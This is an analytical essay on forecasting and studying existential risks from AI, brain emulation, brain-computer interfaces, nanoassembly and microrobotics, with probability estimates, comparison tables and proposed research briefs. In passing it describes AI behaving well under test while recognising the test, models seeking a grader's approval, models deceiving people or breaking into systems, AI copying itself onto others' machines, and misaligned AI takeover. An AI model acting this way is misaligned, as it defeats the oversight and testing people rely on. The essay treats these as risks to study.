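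Both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, but the 421 people in a later survey predicted benchmark scores more accurately. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But the forecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Many had extrapolated from growth of two to three times a year, but revenue was growing nearly fivefold.

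Most of these forecasters were already worried about AI, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later. As with the 2022 tournament, a good record over one to three years is not enough to tell whose view of the coming decades is right. The underestimates of AI's progress and revenue are a reason to move the dates for AI earlier, but they are much weaker evidence about how dangerous it will be.

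### When the argument itself may be wrong

Forecasters sometimes calculate that a disaster has a tiny probability, such as one in a million. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) explain in *Probing the Improbable* why nobody should simply adopt such a number. The calculation gives the risk if the argument behind it is sound, but the argument might rest on a false theory, a bad model or a slip in the arithmetic. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

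P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Experts do make such mistakes. Before the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo in 1954, physicists did their arithmetic correctly but wrongly assumed that one type of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. It reacted, and the bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

AI provides an example of a tiny estimate. Among the figures that Hadshar and the institute collected is one by Fodor, who put the chance of extinction from AI by 2120 at 0.0005%, or 1 in 200,000. Suppose that a reader who found a flaw in Fodor's argument would adopt the superforecasters' 0.38% instead, ignoring the difference in dates. With a 10% chance of a flaw, the reader's estimate should be:

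0.90 × 0.0005% + 0.10 × 0.38% ≈ 0.038%

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Overall risk | Compared with 0.0005% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0009% | About twice as high |
| 1% | 0.0043% | About 9 times as high |
| 10% | 0.038% | About 77 times as high |

In the last row, almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If Fodor had calculated one in a billion instead, the total would still be 0.038%. To justify a much lower total, someone would have to make the argument more reliable, for instance by finding a second one that does not share its assumptions. If each argument had an independent 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be only 1%.

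The same doubt has little effect on a large estimate. If an argument gives a 5% risk but has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is the same 0.38%, the total is about 4.5%. Forecasters should therefore be especially suspicious of very small estimates, including their own.

The formula's result depends on the estimate that replaces the flawed one, so it doesn't make every remote danger serious. Even if Freitas's calculation that heat would slow down runaway nanoreplicators were worthless, the risk for next year would be close to zero, because nobody can build such replicators today. A flaw would matter more for 2076, because it is less certain what people will be able to build by then.

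### The estimates for each technology

The table collects the main numerical estimates for the five technologies. A dash means that no estimate was found, not that the risk is zero. The estimates cover different periods and events, and some are one person's guess, so they can't be used to rank the technologies. The only figure for microrobots is Turchin's estimate for drone swarms, and most of those drones would be too large to count as microrobots. The estimate for brain-computer interfaces includes tyrannies that would have arisen without them.

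The 2022 appraisal gives a 20–70% chance that nanoassembly is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2110. The arrival figure for nanoassembly is the product of these two estimates.

| Technology | Arrival | More than 10% of people die | Extinction | Existential catastrophe, including lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | AGI: 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, calculated from the 2026 panel | By 2100: 2.13% (superforecasters, 2022); 12% (experts, 2022); 2% with slow progress or 10% with rapid progress (experts, 2026) | By 2100: 0.38% (superforecasters, 2022); 3% (experts, 2022) | Takeover: 5% by 2070, later raised to over 10% (Carlsmith); unaligned AI: 10% within 100 years (Ord) |
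| Whole-brain emulation | – | – | – | – |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Dangerous forms common within 100 years: 70–85% (early version of Rafferty's argument) | – | – | Lasting world tyranny within 100 years: 0.85–5.4% (same source) |
| General nanoassembly | 10–35% by 2110, calculated from the 2022 appraisal | – | By 2100: 5% from weapons, 0.5% from an accident (2008 survey) | – |
| Microrobotics | – | – | 1% from drone swarms, no date given (Turchin) | – |

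## How the five risks differ, and what a study of each must answer

A forecaster can't rank the five technologies from the existing estimates, but can compare how each would cause harm. That comparison shows what evidence would raise or lower the estimate of each risk.

The table compares the mature forms of the five technologies on seven questions. The answers are judgements, and some would change with a single discovery. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) makes a similar comparison within AI alone, describing six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions, including intent and reach.

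| Question | Artificial intelligence | Whole-brain emulation | Brain-computer interfaces | General nanoassembly | Microrobotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the danger need a human user? | Not for a takeover; yes for misuse or a coup | Not always, because a copy has its own motives | Yes, almost certainly a government | Yes, except for escaped replicators | Yes |
| Can it copy itself? | Yes, onto suitable computers | Yes, onto suitable computers | No | Factories could build factories; replicators that live in the wild would need a deliberate design | Not without nanoassembly, engineered biology or automated industry |
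| How fast would harm spread? | Days to decades, depending on the route | Slowly while computers are scarce, suddenly if they are cheap | Over decades or centuries | Over days to months | Hours for one attack, months for repeated waves |
| What warning would come first? | Models that deceive people or break into systems, which has already happened | An emulated mammal that learns and remembers | A decoder that reads the attitudes of someone who resists it | A machine that makes most of its own parts | Factories producing self-guided machines by the million |
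| Could people reverse the harm? | Early failures, yes; a takeover, probably not | Yes, while people control the computers | Probably, unless every country fell | Probably after a war; perhaps not after replicators spread | Yes, if enough people survived |
| Who could build it? | Large companies and states, then many others | A state or a very large company | Many companies, but only a state could force it on people | A state or large consortium, then anyone with a factory | Many states and companies, but only a great power could afford billions |
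| Who could judge it? | AI researchers and computer security specialists | Neuroscientists, economists and philosophers of mind | Neuroscientists and scholars of dictatorship | Chemists, physicists and arms control specialists | Robotics engineers and military analysts |

### Aims, copying and warning time

The most important difference is whether the technology has aims of its own. Interfaces, nanofactories and simple robots don't, so a forecaster mainly has to study what their owners want, what they can afford and who could stop them. With AI and emulation, the forecaster also has to study the machine itself, and testing is less informative. A drone will fly for about as long in a war as it did in a test, but an AI that behaves well in a test may have recognised that it was being tested, and may behave differently in use.

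Copying determines whether the danger grows or shrinks after release. A swarm of microrobots is largest at launch, so factory output limits the damage. Replicators would multiply until they ran short of materials or overheated. AI systems and emulations could also multiply, but each copy needs a computer, so the main limits are the supply of chips and the security of data centres.

Whether a study can wait depends on how much warning the risk would give. Countries began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014 and now hope to develop rules by 2028, so an international response can take fourteen years. Brain-computer interfaces would probably give that much warning, because tyranny would spread slowly from one country to the next. AI might not, since its time horizon grew from about an hour to as much as 27 hours in 20 months. So it is reasonable to wait for a clear warning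 before funding a large study of interfaces, but not before funding one of AI.

### Why one general study would not be enough

Each risk depends mainly on a different question. For nanoassembly the question is chemical, and for brain-computer interfaces it is political. For brain emulation, it concerns people's values and what happens when someone copies them. For microrobots, it concerns their numbers and the defences against them. For AI, it concerns the systems' aims and whether people can oversee the systems.

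Evidence that settled one of these questions would hardly affect the others. If chemists proved that a nanofactory could never make its own parts, the risk from nanoassembly would fall almost to zero, but the case against interfaces would not change. A committee of generalists studying all five risks would have to rely on outside specialists for every important judgement. It would probably write most about AI, which has the largest literature, and cover the other four in a few pages each.

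Chin's six AI risks raise the question of how finely to divide the subject. A sensible rule is to separate two dangers when assessing them requires different evidence. A study of AI should therefore treat takeover by misaligned systems separately from seizure of power by people whose AI systems obey them. Microrobots and small drones could share a study, because the danger from both depends on their range, their cost and the countermeasures against them.

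Each risk needs its own study because researchers can't work out how two risks combine until they understand each of them reasonably well. A serious objection is that separate studies could miss ways in which one technology speeds up another. The introduction to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* (2026) warns that people cannot deal with man-made risks in "isolated silos".

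### Which of the five official assessments cover

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the government to assess such dangers. Its examples, in the text on GovInfo, are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from "emerging technologies". A further provision requires the secretary of homeland security to consult experts on all of them.

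RAND carried out the assessment, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). It took its hazards from the law but narrowed "emerging technologies" to AI and synthetic biology, and dealt with synthetic biology under pandemics. AI is therefore the only one of the five technologies it assessed. Emulation comes up in its discussion of what counts as extinction, since some people think humanity would survive as uploaded minds.

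The other four risks would have been hard to include in any case. RAND searched databases of published research for evidence, which favours dangers that many people have already studied. The law also called for an assessment of the next 30 years, until about 2054, and a human brain emulation or a nanofactory might well arrive later. The law defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, which excludes the permanent tyranny that makes brain-computer interfaces worrying.

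Willis and colleagues partly made up for this narrow definition. Besides the number of deaths, they considered damage to ecosystems, to economies and governments, and to people's basic capabilities, such as control over their surroundings. A lasting tyranny would score badly on basic capabilities even if it killed nobody.

In 2024, researchers found little empirical evidence about how likely an AI catastrophe is or how bad it would be, and little rigorous modelling. Experiments and real incidents have since provided much better evidence that AI systems misbehave, but still almost none about whether that misbehaviour could grow beyond human control.

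Other international assessments also start from dangers that people already discuss. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), by the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR), drew on a literature review and a survey. The Global Challenges Foundation included nanotechnology among its twelve risks in 2015. The introduction to its 2026 report gives four examples of man-made risks, and only one, the military use of AI, involves any of the five technologies.

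RAND's assessment is more useful as a model of method than of coverage. Each hazard had its own team of one to three researchers, and every team answered the same questions about causes, consequences, possible responses and the quality of the evidence. The volume contains six short studies, with shared chapters at the beginning and end. A government could study the five technologies in the same way if it chose specialists separately for each.

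### What a study must contain

A substantial study of any of the five needs eight things.

1. A definition of the dangerous form that an outsider could check. The 2022 appraisal of nanotechnology specified products that cost $1,000 a kilogram or less, from machinery that makes its own weight in three days or less.
2. The physical limits, such as energy, heat, range and materials, with calculations that others can repeat using different assumptions.
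3. A range of dates for the arrival of the dangerous form, which may come decades after the first working version.
4. Every step from the capability to a permanent loss, including why people would fail to recover.
5. The defences, including those that people would invent after a first attack.
6. Warning signs specific enough that someone could watch for them.
7. A probability, with reasons for the figure given to each step.
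8. The findings that would change that probability, and by roughly how much.

Existing work is thinnest on the fourth item. Willis and colleagues have high confidence that people can recover from events smaller than a catastrophe, and medium confidence in current knowledge of recovery from past catastrophes. They have low confidence in current knowledge of how a catastrophe would lead to the collapse of civilization or to extinction, and of whether people would recover from a collapse. They point out that low confidence means the best current account could easily change, not that the probability is low.

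Specialists in ordinary disasters divide each risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response, a method that is useful for the fourth and fifth items. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) describes calls to do the same for global catastrophic risks. A study of brain implants would need to cover all four parts. The hazard is a device that can detect or punish disloyalty. Exposure is the number of people who have one, and vulnerability depends on whether they could remove or disable it. The response is what other countries and the regime's own engineers would do.

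Willis and colleagues at RAND would disagree about the seventh item. They chose not to make probabilities their main result because the evidence is sparse and the risks come from such different processes that comparing them by number would hide more than it revealed. For example, they estimate from geological records that the largest class of volcanic eruption has a 0.0067% chance of occurring each year, or about 0.2% over 30 years. The estimates they collected for nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%. Listing both risks in the same column would make their estimates look equally well founded.

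This is a good reason not to rank risks by a single number, but estimates are still worth giving. Readers who get no estimate will make their own, usually without noticing the steps it depends on. Giving a range for every step shows which steps are most uncertain and lets critics say which ones they reject.

The eighth item is rare, but an early version of Rafferty's argument about interfaces includes an example. In it, Rafferty accepts that people could reasonably ignore the risk if the estimates were at least a hundred times too high. The low estimate is 0.85%, so a critic would have to show that the true risk is less than about 0.01% in a hundred years.

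### Five research briefs

A study of AI should examine whether systems more capable than their supervisors will pursue aims that nobody intended, and whether the supervisors could detect this and stop them. An independent team should first repeat the 2026 experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, which found that one model increasingly sought its grader's approval as training went on. The team should test models from several developers, at several stages of training, with and without the usual safety training. The case for expecting an AI takeover would be weaker if safety training removed the tendency even in tests that the models couldn't recognise as tests, and stronger if it only taught the models to hide the tendency.

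The risk from brain emulation depends mainly on whether copied people would keep their values and whose copies would come to outnumber everyone else's. The dispute between Shulman and Hanson depends on how much a group loses when it resets its members, so the first study should build an economic model in which firms and governments choose how often to reset their copies. Data on what organisations lose when experienced staff leave would give the model a realistic starting point. This work would cost far less than scanning a brain and could begin now.

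The deciding question for brain-computer interfaces is whether a regime would last indefinitely if its officers couldn't turn against it. A historian and a political scientist should begin by classifying how past dictatorships ended, then estimate how many would have survived if nobody inside them had been able to defect. Suppose that defections ended 60% of them and that interfaces would have prevented every defection. If the other causes stayed equally common, dictatorships would last 2.5 times as long on average, which would be terrible but not permanent. The argument that interfaces would make tyranny permanent holds only if the share ended by defections is very close to 100%.

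The risk from nanoassembly depends on whether a machine that positions molecules can carry out enough reliable reactions to make all its own parts. Chemists gain little from examining this on their own, so a funder should pay several who have no stake in the answer to list the kinds of reaction a factory would need and check which ones anyone has demonstrated. Their review should not design a route to the technology. The 2022 appraisal warns that research on timelines could help people who want to build nanofactories sooner, so the funder should decide who may read the results before work starts.

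Whether microrobots pose an existential risk depends on whether an attacker could build, deliver and maintain enough of them to reach nearly everyone while people defended themselves. The first study should combine a model of range, cost and breakdowns with trials of unarmed drones against nets, jammers and closed doors in a real town. Of the five studies, this is the cheapest to complete and the most likely to remove its subject from the list of existential risks. The claim that swarms alone could cause extinction would fail if the trials showed that even one person in a thousand would stay out of reach.

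### How much of this work exists

Jehn and colleagues searched a large research database for documents that mentioned "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. The number published each year grew from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. They grouped documents that cited the same sources and identified ten main clusters. The AI cluster had the most papers, followed closely by climate change. The others included pandemics, governance, transhumanism and emerging biotechnologies, but none of the ten was named after emulation, interfaces, nanoassembly or microrobots.

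The lack of a cluster doesn't show that nobody has studied a subject. Nuclear war has no cluster, although scholars have studied it for decades, and the search would have missed any work that didn't use the two phrases. There is more direct evidence that few people have studied the existential risk from brain-computer interfaces. Rafferty called the literature on it "scarce" in 2021, and found that earlier papers on hacking and coercion had considered only the danger to individuals.

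The gap is wider in numbers of people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent people worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on related subjects such as policy. The figures come from organisations' staff pages, LinkedIn profiles, published work and finally intuition. One reader found an organisation listed twice. Another noticed that revisions had always raised the earlier figures, and suggested that the technical count might still be 50–100% too low, which would mean 900 to 1,200 people.

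Fewer people do the kind of study described here than these totals suggest. Most of the technical staff try to make AI models safer or easier to understand, and few trace each step from a capability to a permanent loss. Policy studies of AI are also common. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes how AI could worsen existing dangers such as cyberattacks and the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

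The 2022 appraisal estimated that the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, had the equivalent of 0.2 to 0.6 of a person working on nanoassembly strategy. Researchers concerned with humanity's long-term future added at most half a person, for a total of about one. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* cites an earlier estimate that about 400 people worked on AI safety in the same year.

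The table judges the existing work against the eight requirements. A dash means that no count was found.

| Technology | People working on the risk | Covered best | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | About 1,100 (2025) | Steps to a takeover, arrival dates, warning signs | Whether early failures could grow beyond control |
| Whole-brain emulation | – | What it would take to build one | Any probability of catastrophe |
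| Brain-computer interfaces | – | Steps to a permanent tyranny | Whether a device could read attitudes, and why a regime would never fall |
| General nanoassembly | About 1 (2022) | Physical limits on replicators | Which reactions work, and whether a war would cause a permanent loss |
| Microrobotics | – | Rough costs of an attack with small drones | Tests of defences for a whole population |

Some work on brain emulation is about how it would affect AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of a book by Bostrom, considers whether developing brain emulation before AI would reduce the risk from AI. Answering that would be useful, but it wouldn't show how dangerous a society of emulations would be in itself.

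AI gets by far the most study, and probably should, because it is the most advanced of the five and the most likely to do serious harm soon. But adding ten people to a field of 1,100 would make little difference, while the first ten full-time researchers on nanoassembly could complete most of the eight items. A funder with a small budget might therefore learn more per dollar from the neglected technologies, even if AI poses most of the risk.

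### Three ways a study can go wrong

A study can prove that a technology is feasible and stop there. An early version of Rafferty's argument gave dangerous interfaces a 70% chance of becoming common, and estimated the overall risk at 0.85%. If engineers proved tomorrow that such devices would become common, the estimate would rise only to:

0.30 × 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 1.2%

The 5% in this calculation is the chance that mass control would spread to all the major powers, and it matters far more than the engineering. Similarly, even if Drexler had completely won his debate with Smalley, that would not have settled whether a war fought with nanofactories would do permanent harm.

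Researchers can also treat a catastrophe as if it were extinction. By the superforecasters' 2022 estimates, only about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, so treating the two as the same would exaggerate the risk of extinction more than fiftyfold. This error is easy to make because the early stages of a disaster are much easier to model than the fate of the last survivors. RAND avoided it in its 2025 study of AI and extinction by examining what would happen to people in isolated communities.

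The third error is borrowing an argument from another technology. The 70% figure for interfaces, for instance, rested on a survey about AGI. This error is especially likely with microrobots, because people assume they have the exponential growth of nanoreplicators, the range of much larger drones and the cunning of a superintelligent AI, when they have none of these. An argument that needs all three is about a danger from nanoassembly or AI, and the robots' small size adds very little to it.

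## How each technology changes the arrival and danger of the others

The main objection to studying the five risks separately is that they aren't independent. If AI could do scientific research on its own, the other four technologies might all arrive sooner. A study of nanoassembly that assumed human chemists were doing the research would then be badly wrong about timing, even if its chemistry was sound.

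The table lists the main links. Neuroscience and nanoscale probes aren't among the five technologies, but each could affect at least one of them.

| An advance in | Could affect | By |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Emulation and nanoassembly | Doing most of the research |
| AI | Interfaces and microrobots | Decoding brain signals; steering swarms |
| Nanoscale probes | Emulation and interfaces | Recording living neurons in fine detail |
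| Neuroscience | AI | Revealing how the brain learns |
| Emulation | AI | Supplying copies of skilled researchers |
| Nanoassembly | AI | Making computers cheaper and more powerful |

### AI as a researcher

The link from AI to nanoassembly has the clearest numerical estimates. The 2022 appraisal *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* gives the technology a 4–5% chance of arriving by 2040, but only a 1–2% chance of arriving by then and before transformative AI. So about two-thirds of the total probability comes from scenarios in which transformative AI arrives first.

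The appraisal's median date for the technology, if it is possible at all, is 2110. If AI took over the research in 2035 and worked ten times as fast as people, the remaining 75 years of work would take seven and a half years, and the median date would move to the early 2040s.

The tenfold speed is invented and may be too high, because AI can speed up thinking much more than it can speed up experiments. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo used earlier to estimate how many chips an emulation would need, estimates that a superintelligent AI would take about six months at the very best, and more realistically over a year, to produce a human emulation. Laboratory-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before they can be used in experiments. Preparing the brain tissue takes several weeks, and a careful team would emulate a mouse before destroying a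 human brain. Nanoassembly has no such list of known steps, so its minimum delay is harder to estimate.

Several of the technologies might therefore arrive within a few years of one another, leaving governments little time to regulate one before the next appeared. AI could also speed up work on defences, so earlier arrival would not always mean greater danger.

Technologies outside the five can have similar effects. Quantum computers, for example, could use quantum physics to simulate molecules, which ordinary computers do very slowly. In *Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk*, Schiffer (2022) worries that such simulations could reduce the laboratory work needed to make a virus more dangerous, or help a misaligned AI, though they might also reduce some risks. One objection to the idea that AI could quickly design nanomachines is that accurate calculations for large groups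 of atoms take too much computing, and quantum simulations would weaken that objection. Schiffer cites an extrapolation that gives an even chance of large quantum computers in the 2040s, but warns that it rests on very few data points.

### Eth's three routes to human-level AI

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares three routes. Programmers could write AI from scratch, which is closest to how companies build today's leading systems. They could also borrow some of the brain's methods, which Eth calls neuromorphic AI, or emulate a particular person's brain.

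Eth expects safety to follow a J-shaped curve as AI becomes more like a brain, falling at first and then rising well above where it started. AI written from scratch is hard to align with human values. Borrowing a few of the brain's methods would make it messier and even harder to align, without giving it compassion. Only a nearly complete copy of a decent person would bring human values with it.

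Eth thinks emulation will probably require nanoscale neural probes, devices small enough to record activity inside the connections between neurons in a living brain. Much of the brain's computing happens at that scale, and it involves around 10 common chemical messengers and 200 less common ones. Existing methods need dead tissue, lack the necessary detail or follow too few cells at a time.

Neuromorphic AI probably would not need the probes, because its designers could fill gaps in their knowledge with their own methods. Eth concludes that better probes would favour emulation over neuromorphic AI, while advances in neuroscience without better probes would favour neuromorphic AI.

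Others doubt that the probes are needed. In a 2008 plan for emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed combining scans of dead brains with laboratory experiments on neurons. The 2026 memo describes a similar method in which researchers grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and examine how they change. A million of these measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many are needed. Eth's best reply is that cells in a dish may behave differently from cells in a brain.

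The probes would not require a nanofactory, so they could arrive even if general nanoassembly is impossible. Eth hopes they would also improve brain-computer interfaces and help people work with AI. Although the probes could be a safeguard against one risk, they might increase another by giving a dictatorship detailed readings of people's brains, which present devices can't provide.

### Whether emulation research lowers or raises AI risk

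In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon presents the hopeful case that emulated researchers might build AI more carefully than living ones. They could also build it faster, so AI would soon follow emulation. A developer could restart an emulated researcher from the same saved state many times, see how it behaved, and give it a narrow role that suited it. Because emulations would be roughly human, people could prepare many of the safeguards in advance.

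Salamon also imagines a country that reaches emulation four years before its rivals, the lead the United States had with the atomic bomb. If its emulations ran a thousand times as fast as people, they would have 4,000 years of their own time to work on safety. On early hardware, which the memo limits to about five times human speed, the same lead would still give them 20 years.

Eth reports that Bostrom objected for a different reason. Bostrom argued that AI written from scratch will eventually be more powerful than any emulation, so humanity will have to face the transition to it anyway, and building emulations first would add another dangerous transition. Eth answers that intelligent, ethical emulations would make the later transition much safer, but accepts that economic competition among them might lead firms to neglect safeguards.

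Some invented numbers show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that building AI directly carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe and that the transition to emulation carries 3%. If r is the risk from AI that emulations then build, emulation first is safer only if:

1 − 0.97 × (1 − r) < 10%, so r < 7.2%

Emulations would have to reduce the risk from AI by more than a quarter. Suppose that 30% of attempts at emulation instead produce neuromorphic (brain-inspired) AI, which carries a 20% risk. The attempt would then be worthwhile only if r, the risk from AI once emulations exist, were below 2.8%, which is much harder to achieve. The value of emulation research therefore depends heavily on how often it would lead to neuromorphic AI instead.

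The forum essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that this is the likely result. Its strongest premise is that scientists will be able to emulate parts of a brain, perhaps including the way neurons learn, before they can emulate a whole one. AI developers could take one useful part, enlarge it and train it without the rest, but a safe emulation would need nearly everything, including whatever makes people care about one another. According to the essay, a finished emulation would be welcome, but solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm.

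Using machine learning to fill gaps in the emulation would make this worse. Training rewards whatever works, even if a human brain does it differently, so the result might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then gradually become something else.

According to *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), Anders Sandberg and Randal Koene, who founded the Carboncopies Foundation to promote emulation, were less worried at a 2019 workshop because they thought scientists might copy the brain's low-level processes without learning much about how it produces intelligence. Wiley replies that pure copying is impractical because any realistic project would have to model and test small pieces of brain. Wiley adds that tools that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of one.

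A commenter on the essay defends mapping the brain's connections. The commenter argues that a full map would reveal little more about how the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns, because thousands of small studies have already examined this. The map could reveal much more about the deeper regions that produce innate drives such as compassion, which might help people design AI with good motives.

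Another commenter thinks the worry is mostly irrelevant, since AI companies are advancing quickly without help from neuroscience. The author's reply is the best argument in the exchange. If a finished emulation could do something decisive that AI can't, researchers will have put that ability into a computer some time before they finish the emulation, and AI developers could then copy it. If an emulation could do no such thing, it would not help people control AI.

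How much this matters depends on the size of the effect. An appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how far $100 million of emulation research would bring AI forward. It assumes that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress and that the money would be about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience:

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

Other assumptions give answers from 0.2 to 4 days. The 3% is a judgement based on how few recent advances in AI came from neuroscience. The net-harm essay accepts that few did, but attributes this to how little anyone has understood about the brain so far. A project close to success might contribute far more than the average.

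The memo's author thinks the benefits of emulation would be small too, because it will probably arrive after AGI, too late to help unless countries agree to halt AI development. They give a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle, and then a 10% chance that politics would allow a halt, or 1% for both.

Small emulation projects therefore probably neither raise nor lower AI risk much. The net-harm argument is more convincing for large projects that aim to discover how the brain learns. The essay describes a company called Flourish, with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist hopes to find the brain's "core algorithm". Such a project could speed up AI without producing an emulation.

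### Differential technological development

Trying to change the order in which technologies arrive is called differential technological development. Bostrom introduced it in the 2002 paper as slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, goes through the original argument step by step.

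Bostrom started from the premise that anything profitable is hard to ban. An imperfect ban on ozone-destroying chemicals is good enough, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could be fatal. People can still influence how quickly each technology develops, and so perhaps which comes first. Bostrom wanted defences against nanotechnology in place before many countries or groups could attack with it.

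Bostrom also wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology. A superintelligent AI could help people quickly build defences against nanoreplicators, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. His main exception was that nanotechnology might have to come first if it was important to reach superintelligence through brain emulation, because nanotechnology would make scanning brains much easier.

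Nielsen points out that the argument fails if AI helps attackers more than defenders. Nielsen also suspects that few people would now describe work on superintelligence as protective, and wonders whether opinions follow whichever danger people are discussing most, which in 2002 was nanotechnology. AI has since advanced far ahead of nanoassembly, as Bostrom hoped, but nobody planned this for the sake of safety.

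People also disagree about which technologies are protective. Nielsen has heard some well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive and others obviously offensive. Even a missile shield, which looks defensive, might make a country readier to strike first because it felt safe. Bostrom's 2002 list of protective technologies included surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk unless people design it very carefully.

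Even if people agreed on the best order, it might be impossible to achieve. Salamon was least certain about this part of the plan, because more funding for computers, brain imaging or computational neuroscience would speed up brain-like AI as well as emulation. Restricting chips to slow AI would also slow emulation, which needs them too. As an example of how effective such restrictions can be, Nielsen describes how the United States pressed ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips, to limit sales to China. Governments could slow AI this way, but to put emulation first they would also have to control what people used their chips for.

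Eth prefers speeding up safeguards to slowing dangerous work. Far fewer people work on safeguards, so each additional person makes more difference. Companies would resist a slowdown, and if only the cautious ones agreed, the careless ones would take the lead. Nielsen thinks this kind of reasoning dismisses bans too easily. An imperfect ban can still help, just as a lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar, and public opposition seems to have made some kinds of nuclear technology too expensive to develop.

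Markets alone won't ensure that these technologies arrive in a safe order. Nielsen observes that markets handle a danger well when it immediately harms the customer. Three of the first commercial jets, the Comet airliners, crashed in their first year, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. An AI takeover or a war fought with nanofactories would mostly harm people who had never bought the product, and there might be no chance to try again.

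Efforts to change the order in which technologies arrive are therefore most promising when they speed up a safeguard that clearly helps defenders and does little for attackers, such as sensors that detect airborne replicators. Emulation and brain-computer interfaces don't meet this standard, because people still disagree about whether they would make the world safer.

### Counting the same futures twice

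Dependence between risks also affects the arithmetic. The chance that at least one of two catastrophes happens is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If forecasters add separate risk estimates for two technologies, they count twice any catastrophe that involves both. This hardly matters when such catastrophes are unlikely, but it matters a great deal if AI takes over by means of nanotechnology, because both estimates include that outcome.

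All the numbers in this example are invented. Imagine 1,000 possible futures, 600 with powerful AI and 400 without. AI causes an existential catastrophe in 60 of the 600. Nanoassembly plays a part in a catastrophe in 34 futures, 30 with powerful AI and 4 without. In 20 of those 30, a misaligned AI uses nanotechnology to take over, so these 20 are also among the 60 catastrophes caused by AI.

The second column of numbers shows what would happen if governments halved the number of futures with powerful AI without changing the rates within each group.

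| Futures out of 1,000 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With powerful AI | 600 | 300 |
| AI catastrophe | 60 | 30 |
| Nanoassembly catastrophe | 34 | 22 |
| Counted in both rows above | 20 | 10 |
| At least one catastrophe | 74 | 42 |

Adding the separate estimates would put the original risk at 9.4%, when it is actually 7.4%. The error would be larger after the change, because a separate study of nanoassembly would still give 34 catastrophes. Adding that to the new figure for AI would give 6.4%, although the true risk had fallen to 4.2%. The separate study would not show that the AI policy also reduced the risk from nanoassembly by about a third.

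If AI mostly helped people build defences, a lower chance of AI might mean a higher chance of catastrophe from nanoassembly. A forecaster can't tell from a single figure for each technology whether AI would raise or lower that risk overall.

### Studying society's weak points as a whole

Some researchers would not organise research on existential risk by technology. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) describes three waves of this research. The first grew out of transhumanism and the second out of effective altruism. The third borrows from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, and concentrates on global systems.

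Three papers argue for this approach. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that researchers pay too much attention to spectacular hazards and too little to why societies are vulnerable to them. Several ordinary failures might combine into a catastrophe that nobody would have predicted from any one alone. Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, sort scenarios by which critical system breaks down, how the harm spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, want more complex assessments that include vulnerability and response, and criticise the field for relying on the values of a small group.

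Weak computer security might make all five technologies more dangerous. It might let an AI copy itself onto other people's machines, or let an emulation steal the computers it needs. It might also let attackers take over brain implants, remove the limits on what a nanofactory can make, or turn a swarm of microrobots against its owner. Security might be a side issue in five separate studies, but it would rank near the top in a study of the weaknesses these technologies share. Better security would be useful even if the forecasts for some of the technologies were badly wrong.

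The best objection to a joint model of these risks is that it is only as good as the information people put into it. Calculating how AI would change the risk from nanoassembly requires knowing whether nanoassembly is held back by a lack of ideas, which AI could supply, or by slow experiments, and only chemists can answer that. Different hazards also need different responses. Shelters that protected people from drones would do little against a permanent tyranny, and a generally resilient society might still have no defence against replicators.

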